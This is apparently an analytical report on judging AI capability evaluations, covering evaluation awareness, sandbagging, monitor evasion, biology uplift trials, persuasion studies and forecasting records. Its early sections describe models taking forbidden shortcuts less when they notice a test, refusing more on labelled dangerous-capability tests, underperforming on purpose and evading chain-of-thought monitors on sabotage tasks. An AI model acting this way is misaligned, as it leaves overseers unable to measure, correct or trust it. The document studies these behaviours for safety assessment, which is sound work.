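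In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. That fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The drop for Fable 5.2 still fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the purpose of a test matters more than the mere fact of one, because the line also hints at what the testers are measuring. peralice calls the results very tentative. The work took only a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice chose the line that seemed most revealing.

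A drop like this could also hide a skill from testers. If a model uses an exploit in 34% of runs, there is only a 2% chance that testers won't see it in ten runs. If the rate falls to 7%, that chance rises to 48%, so a tester could easily conclude that the model never found the exploit.

A model that recognizes a dangerous-capability test can also score lower because it refuses to do the task. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a METR report in which evaluators planted fake labels inside tasks for GPT-5. The model refused more often when a label identified the task as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, and it rarely mentioned the label in its final answer. Because refusals are visible, evaluators can correct for them. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some of its tests to get a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. This avoids mistaking refusal for inability, but it can make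 a model that refuses more often look more capable.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is harder to correct for because the result looks like genuine inability. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, which considers models that hold back on dangerous-capability tests, either on a person's instructions or by their own choice. A model with aims its developer did not intend might underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

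Developers hope to catch this by monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. In August 2025, METR found that models from three companies struggled to evade such monitoring. Two months later, it reported that small models could learn to evade larger monitors, although the monitors detected harder hidden tasks more easily.

By September 2026 the evidence was worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could strategically underperform in tests without being detected and could evade OpenAI's internal monitors on some sabotage tasks. OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, so these results show what it can do under instruction, not that it holds back of its own accord. OpenAI also found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Still, an inability argument that relied on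 monitors to expose sandbagging would be hard to defend for this model.

Test results for GPT-6.2 Astra show how hard it is to recognise sandbagging. According to thezvi, the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on one set of OpenAI's biology tests and slightly better on the set for OpenAI's highest threshold. An outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. thezvi's best guess is that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and held back, deliberately or not. The results could also disagree because the testers used different tests and may have elicited the model's abilities differently. Running each tester's tests with the others' harnesses would help to separate these explanations.

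How much sandbagging matters also depends on the threat. If a model underperforms for everyone, including criminals who ask it for help, its hidden ability adds little to the risk of misuse. The danger is greater if it underperforms only for testers or might use the ability for its own ends.

### The circularity in trusting a low score

How much a low score should reassure a tester depends on how often a strong model would get one. Suppose the tester initially thinks a model is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that a weak model always scores low.

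| Chance that a strong model scores low | Chance that the model is strong, after a low score |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the test provides no information. A tester who argues that the first row applies because the model is too weak to hold back convincingly is assuming what the test was supposed to establish.

Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their developers, proposes measuring the abilities a model would need for concealment, such as noticing that it is being tested and hiding its reasoning from monitors. If a model lacks these abilities, testers can trust its other results more. But tests may understate these abilities too. In April 2026, for example, METR measured how well four models could follow instructions about the form of their own chain of thought. A small amount of fine-tuning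 roughly tripled the average success rate on tasks unlike those in the training, though only from 2.9% to 8.8%.

The reasoning isn't circular for every model. We can tell without a concealment test that GPT-2 could not have carried out a plan to deceive its testers. Models also seem to acquire these abilities gradually, and may show some skill at concealment before they are good enough to hide it. Testers did see the ability appear between METR's results in August 2025 and OpenAI's in September 2026, which supports this. The argument is weaker if a model improves a lot between tests.

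Fine-tuning is one way to address this problem, because it can bring out an ability whatever the reason the model didn't show it. Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that this works well when testers have good demonstrations. Without them, testers depend on reinforcement learning, and a model that recognised the purpose of the training might avoid making the attempts that would reveal its ability.

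Researchers can measure a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. This might show, for instance, that the model treats a biology exam as an evaluation and that this affects its answers. But Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Finding no sign of concealment is reassuring only if the same tools reliably detect it in models where researchers have deliberately introduced it.

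Testers can also look for evidence that the model has little opportunity or reason to distort its results. If it does well at chemistry, laboratory planning and reading scientific papers but fails a dangerous task that combines them, the failure deserves investigation. Testers can also compare its test results with its performance in ordinary use, although users rarely ask for anything close to the most dangerous tasks. This comparison can be distorted too, because Hsu and Arnesen's models sometimes misidentified real use as a test. Anthropic plans to make its tests more realistic and to keep parallel lines of argument, so that its safety case doesn't rest on behaviour in tests alone.

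Combining such evidence helps if each kind fails for different reasons. The tester in the middle row of the table is left with a 33% chance that the model is strong. Suppose fine-tuning then also fails to bring out the ability, and that it would miss a hidden ability one time in five. The chance falls to 9% if those misses are unrelated to the reasons for the original low score, but stays at 33% if fine-tuning misses exactly the strong models that score low on the original test.

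## Trials with people: measuring what a system adds

Better elicitation can show what a model is able to do, but a person who wants to misuse the model still has to get that ability out of it and act on the answers. Uplift trials test whether people can do this, and they follow the design of a medical trial:

1. The researchers choose a primary outcome, the result that will decide whether the system helped, and register it in advance. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and report whichever difference looked largest.
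2. They assign participants at random to work with or without the system, so that skill and motivation are likely to be similar in both groups.
3. They compare the groups' success rates. If 10% succeed without the system and 15% with it, the uplift is five percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5.

A trial can give a different result from a test of the model alone, in either direction. The model may be able to produce the right procedure, but a novice may ask the wrong question or fail to notice a wrong answer. Or a model that can't finish the task may still supply the one thing a person was missing. The result also depends on the comparison group, since excellent instructions add nothing if people can find equally good ones with a search engine. For misuse, a trial therefore tests the harm premise more directly than a benchmark does.

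### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Using harmless materials, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, without written procedures, and had to choose what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

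Of the 153 participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

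Other results slightly favoured the AI group. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

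Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from AI lowering the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the primary outcome would have had with more successes. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, interprets the results in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as giving some confidence that there was no large effect.

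### How many participants a firmer answer would need

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder. The internet group's success rate was only 6.6%, which left the trial with about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

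The number of people needed in each group for 90% power, using the same kind of test that Hong and colleagues planned with, is roughly

*n* = 8.6 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ the rate with it. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of participants. Starting from 6.6% without AI, the formula gives these figures:

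| True effect of AI | Success rate with AI | People needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five times the success rate | 33% | About 35 |
| Twice the success rate | 13.2% | About 350 |
| 1.4 times the success rate | 9.2% | About 1,800 |

The trial was therefore large enough to detect a fivefold effect but much too small to detect the modest effect that its pooled analysis suggests. It cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), which helped to run it. That is about $12,400 per participant. At the same rate, a trial that could detect a doubling would cost nearly $9 million, and one that could detect a 1.4-fold effect would cost about $45 million. The real figures might be lower, because METR says most of the costs were fixed. A cheaper solution would be to use progress through the steps as the primary outcome, since few people finish but almost everyone makes some progress.

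Even a clear positive result would not have shown that the models were dangerous. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to do much more, although some attackers would have more experience and more than eight weeks.

Experts and forecasters expect the risk of harm to rise less steeply than success in the laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift only about doubled the estimated risk.

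### Why written tests gave the opposite result

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large uplift with many of the same models. The participants were also novices in biology, but they answered written questions and did computer tasks instead of laboratory work. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold.

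On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the samples were small. Ten people did the written tests, alternating with and without AI, and 47 others did the computer tasks. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

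The two studies are compatible because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that the main obstacle for an untrained person in biology is often skill rather than knowledge. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like.

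The novices also had trouble using the knowledge that the models did have. Experts write benchmark questions with the right terms and the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and cannot easily recognise a bad answer. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was about equally likely to request the right ones. If AI helps with the easier steps but not the hardest, the number of people who finish may hardly change.

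Part of the difference may come from users failing to draw out what the models can do. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the novices with AI scored 25% and the models alone scored 49%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. More practised users might have got further, though the people in that trial who used AI most were no more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

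Uplift also depends on what the comparison group has access to. For one task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper that described the key method. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with AI scored 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. AI may have helped on other tasks largely by finding the kind of information that participants in this task were given.

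### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

People who use an AI system can misjudge how much it helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) reports a trial in which experienced programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed that it had.

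The models in that trial date from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. AI would save 20% overall, but if the programmer withholds those four tasks, the trial will find no saving. The follow-up also paid $50 an hour instead of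 $150, which may have put off more people. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. In a progress report, METR (2026) still concluded that newer models speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

The original trial is still useful evidence about self-assessment. AI developers often rely on impressions when judging their systems. Anthropic, for example, judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below its researchers partly from their daily use of it. The programmers in METR's trial overestimated AI and were wrong about whether it helped at all. Their mistake is no reason to think that Anthropic's staff underestimate AI, but staff who have no comparison group could be wrong in either direction.

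Participants' opinions in the laboratory trial also shifted between the second and eighth weeks. People with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. METR (2026) regards surveys as flawed but useful, because they are cheap and can address questions that would be hard to study otherwise. It says their most severe problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

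### Persuasion: a system above the experts

Trials can also have a system compete with people instead of helping them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The next table shows how much each kind of persuader changed the ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

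| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, could prepare for weeks, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

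The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so the AI did not have to be more truthful or better informed than its opponents.

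In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and most people would not give a campaign 14 minutes. The experiments therefore don't show that AI could swing an election, but they do show that it was above human level at persuasion in short text conversations, where the comparison group included world champions.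 An assessor who had judged AI's general usefulness from the laboratory trial would have been badly wrong about persuasion.

### Results about superseded models

The results of a good trial reflect the mistakes users make, and its comparison group provides a human baseline that benchmarks often lack. Before the laboratory trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could do the lab work with only the internet. METR expects the trial's answer to make any larger uplift in future trials easier to interpret.

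The main weakness is delay. The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it on 18 February 2026. METR counted four new frontier models that appeared while the trial was running. By the month of publication, the longest time horizon in Lee's figures had roughly quadrupled. No one appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Citing the original trial as evidence that a current model is harmless therefore also requires the time premise.

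According to METR, AI companies usually plan to release a model within a few days to a few weeks of finishing its training. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year to set up and run. METR thinks the main obstacle to running more trials is a shortage of people who can organise them, since the cost was comparable to that of developing a leading biology benchmark. It proposes a trial about every six months, covering several models at once, to check what scores on the faster benchmarks mean. If novices got little uplift from a model with a certain benchmark score, they would probably get little from a later model with a similar score. This reasoning is weakest for a model that scores higher than any in the trials, which is the case a safety assessor most needs to judge.

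METR limits this proposal to releases a developer can reverse, so it doesn't cover models with published weights. Because safety filters take months to build, METR also wants developers to have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

Trials are hardest to run at the higher capability thresholds, where developers still argue that their systems are too weak to be dangerous. Testing whether AI helps specialists design a new weapon would require teams of experts, who are harder to recruit than novices. It would also require a way to measure success at work that nobody has done before. METR wants researchers to start piloting such trials now, because the methods will need several rounds of revision.

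## Forecasts and expert opinion: the record

Anyone who uses last year's trial to judge this year's model safe is predicting that the gap between AI and people has not closed since then. Brookings made a similar prediction about the whole industry when it wrote of "plenty of time", and many such forecasts are now old enough to check.

### The fire-alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known argument against waiting until AI is visibly close to human level in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay starts from a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back mainly because they fear looking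 foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky argues that nothing will play this role for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign that it is near. Even the inventors of a technology may think it is far away shortly before they build it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky's point is that not knowing how to build something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty, so the feeling is weak evidence of how long it will take. He doesn't claim that technologies that seem fifty years away always arrive in two.

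He also thinks researchers who call AGI distant are mostly reporting how hard their work is with current tools. He asked people how long it takes before one graduate can do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five years.

Another of his examples is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933. *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, defends the remark. Rutherford was talking about nuclear reactions that his colleagues produced by firing protons from an accelerator, and nobody could have run a power station that way. But Leo Szilard, another physicist, read about the speech in *The Times* and on the same day thought of a chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction releases neutrons that set off more, and nine years later Fermi's reactor produced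 one.

Rutherford was right about the method he had considered, but his prediction about atomic power failed because someone found another method. A judgment of a model based on a test result can fail in the same way when someone builds a better harness.

### Predictions that came too early

Experts have also overestimated how fast AI would progress. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

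AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that grades "the loudest public predictions about AI", marks Hinton's prediction as missed. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven predictions, and only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other failures were predictions that by the end of 2025 AI agents would join the workforce, AI would write 90% of code, and AI would be smarter than any human.

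A tally like this counts a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at 18 months of forecasts and judged that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. A year's delay might matter a great deal to an investor, but it should matter less to a developer deciding whether to start building safeguards, because the capability still arrives.

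### Why famous failures prove little

Yudkowsky's examples point in the opposite direction from the ledger's, and both sets are poor samples. People remember a prediction because it failed badly or because a famous person made it. Suppose experts make 1,000 predictions that some technology is more than ten years away, and 900 of them are right. If historians remember half of the failures and 2% of the successes, we will hear about 50 failures and 18 successes. About 74% of the predictions we hear about were wrong, compared with 10% of all the predictions the experts made.

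To get a fair sample of forecasts, someone has to write the questions before knowing the answers, set rules for judging them, record every forecast and publish all the results. The questions should cover both slow and fast periods of progress. A single advance in training can raise scores on ten benchmarks in the same year, so forecasts about those benchmarks are not ten independent tests.

Forecasts also depend on how the questions are worded. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Some gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people within 121 years, while others, asked about every *task*, gave 44 years. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the researchers can't have had a stable view of the date. Professional forecasters also make mistakes with wording. According to comments on the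 Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its report because of how one question asked panellists to predict the panel's own later judgement.

### What the surveys found

A survey of 421 people, who made their forecasts around the end of 2024, comes closest to a fair sample. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares those forecasts with what happened. The group expected fast progress, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

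| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

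These are good forecasts for a year of rapid change, though the FrontierMath one was easier than it looks because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 24% around the time of the survey. The largest error was on the hacking benchmark, the one most closely tied to a dangerous capability. Epoch AI suggests this was because some forecasters stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend, and because many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

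The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated the last risk because they did not expect models to give meaningful help to non-experts. But events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. If the three outcomes were independent and the medians correct, all three would happen 12% of the time. The increases also reflect OpenAI's judgement of its models, and the laboratory trial with novices found no clear uplift from mid-2025 models.

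People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their one-year forecasts as those who expected them later. One entrant reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

#### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers who regularly answer questions about AI. Members of the public and superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, answer them too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2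 scored 33% after the survey closed.

A reader of that post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The panel's question was also about the best score by any model, and the more models are tested, the more likely it is that one scores high by luck. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of problems, since the benchmark's problems change.

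One result on 15 problems doesn't show that the panel is badly wrong about AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute had found the same bias before, when experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Todd found that experts forecast too little progress and superforecasters even less, although most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

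A developer who quotes only the median forecast also leaves out how much forecasters disagree and how uncertain each of them is. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on the programming benchmark by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's uncertainty for the other half.

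The forecasts missed by the most in mathematics. Todd writes that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. There are seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take years. In November the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis. If either proof holds, the researchers' median was 28 years too late. Murphy and colleagues' panel was closer, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd had put the chance of success by the end of 2027 at 7%.

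### Scores that start near zero

Very low scores have been especially poor predictors of how long a gap would last. In July 2025 the best score on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section, was about 5%. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI had corrected errors in the problems by then, but this explains little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original problems impossible to answer correctly, a 5% score would have meant solving only about 9% of the rest. On ARC-AGI-3 the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in early September, on the ARC Prize Foundation's Standard harness.

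Todd blames some of his own errors on misreading low scores. He had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The logistic curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index makes the same point. Suppose a model family's best score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, and the underlying capability keeps growing at that speed:

| Year | Straight-line forecast | Logistic forecast |
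| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 26% |
| 5 | 12% | 42% |
| 6 | 14% | 60% |

The two forecasts hardly differ for two years, and then the straight line is far too low. But extending a logistic curve can also produce forecasts that are too high. Some forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted a sharp rise in the SWE-bench Verified score because it had reached the steep part of the curve, but the score fell short of their forecast.

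FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 are also selected examples, included because their scores rose so fast. They show that a score near zero doesn't guarantee years of safety, but they don't show how often such scores rise within a year. Developers may also have trained their models on similar problems once the benchmarks attracted attention. If so, the gains might not carry over to other tasks, though a developer could presumably train a model for a dangerous task in the same way.

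### Sudden abilities

Some abilities seem to appear without warning. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as arithmetic with several digits, models performed at about the level of chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. If dangerous abilities behave this way, a score of zero for a developer's current model doesn't rule out a jump in the next one.

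Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model whose accuracy on each digit rises steadily will seem to improve suddenly at sums. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic turned into smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tasks were scored with either an all-or-nothing match or a multiple-choice score that jumps in a similar way.

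A task of 20 steps, all of which must succeed, shows the effect:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Accuracy per step rises by only 15 percentage points between the first row and the fourth, but success on the whole task rises about thirtyfold.

A 20-step attack on a power station fails if the attacker completes only 18 steps, so the harm can jump even when the skill behind it grows steadily. Measuring accuracy per step can still give testers some warning, as in the simulated 32-step attack.

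#### Predicting a jump in advance

This works if the tester knows what the steps are and can score each one. OpenAI reported an early success in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before it finished training GPT-4, it predicted how well the model would do on most of a set of programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with a thousandth of the computation or less. It used a logarithmic scale, on which improvement was steady. But it left out the 15 hardest problems, where results from smaller models are least informative. It also reported that some abilities remained hard to predict.

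Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied tasks on which existing models still performed at chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task made the jump above chance appear in weaker models. By tracking how the jump shifted as they added training examples, they could estimate when it would appear without fine-tuning. In some cases they could predict an ability that would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

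Forecasting across a fourfold increase in training computation gives a developer useful warning if it scales up gradually, but little if it makes a larger leap. The method also needs examples of the task, which are scarce for novel weapons. Because it tracks increases in training computation, it wouldn't predict the effect of a new harness that raises an existing model's success rate per step from 80% to 95%.

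### How forecasts of automated AI research have moved

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. It was among the most aggressive forecasts of its time, and its predictions were specific enough to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who also worked on the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%.

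The grade depends on how the predictions are combined. Grouping them by category gave 58–66%, while treating each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The SWE-bench Verified score was 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. By either method, the forecast, which many people dismissed as hype, was moderately too fast. Naam is harsher, estimating that the scenario overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

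The forecasters' dates have since moved earlier. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their dates moved only slightly in August. In November, all the forecasters involved said that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the main reason as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

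After investigating Anthropic's research for 11 weeks, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. In the most aggressive version of their own model three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance.

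METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam argues that some of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with competitors, and cites economists who attribute much of the rise to spending and other inputs. METR was confident that growth in training computation was not the cause, but other kinds of spending could still explain it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with moving the dates earlier but still put the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%. He complained that forecasters should have moved them sooner, because the companies had been describing the acceleration for months.

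Anthropic staff told METR that the research speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers, with little fully autonomous work, according to the report as quoted by Zvi. A model can therefore make research much faster while remaining less capable than the researchers it assists. An assessor who watched only for AI that could replace those researchers would have missed most of the speed-up.

### Asking for a specific prediction

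At a conference some time before his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky heard most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody would manage in the next two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other predicted that no system would reach 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then 50–60%, and within months a paper reported about 70%. When Yudkowsky wrote the essay, the prediction had not failed, but it still had a year left.

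A developer that calls its model far below human level could name the easiest dangerous task that it is confident its next model will fail. Outsiders could then check that prediction before the next release. The 2025 survey suggests how much room for error to leave. A group that expected rapid progress made a forecast on hacking that was still 20 points too low after one year.

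## Case reports: developers' verdicts and what followed

A developer's decision about whether a model has reached a capability threshold is a prediction that outsiders can later check against events. In the best-known early decision of this kind, the developer judged the model dangerous, and that judgment now looks excessive.

### GPT-2: a warning that came too early

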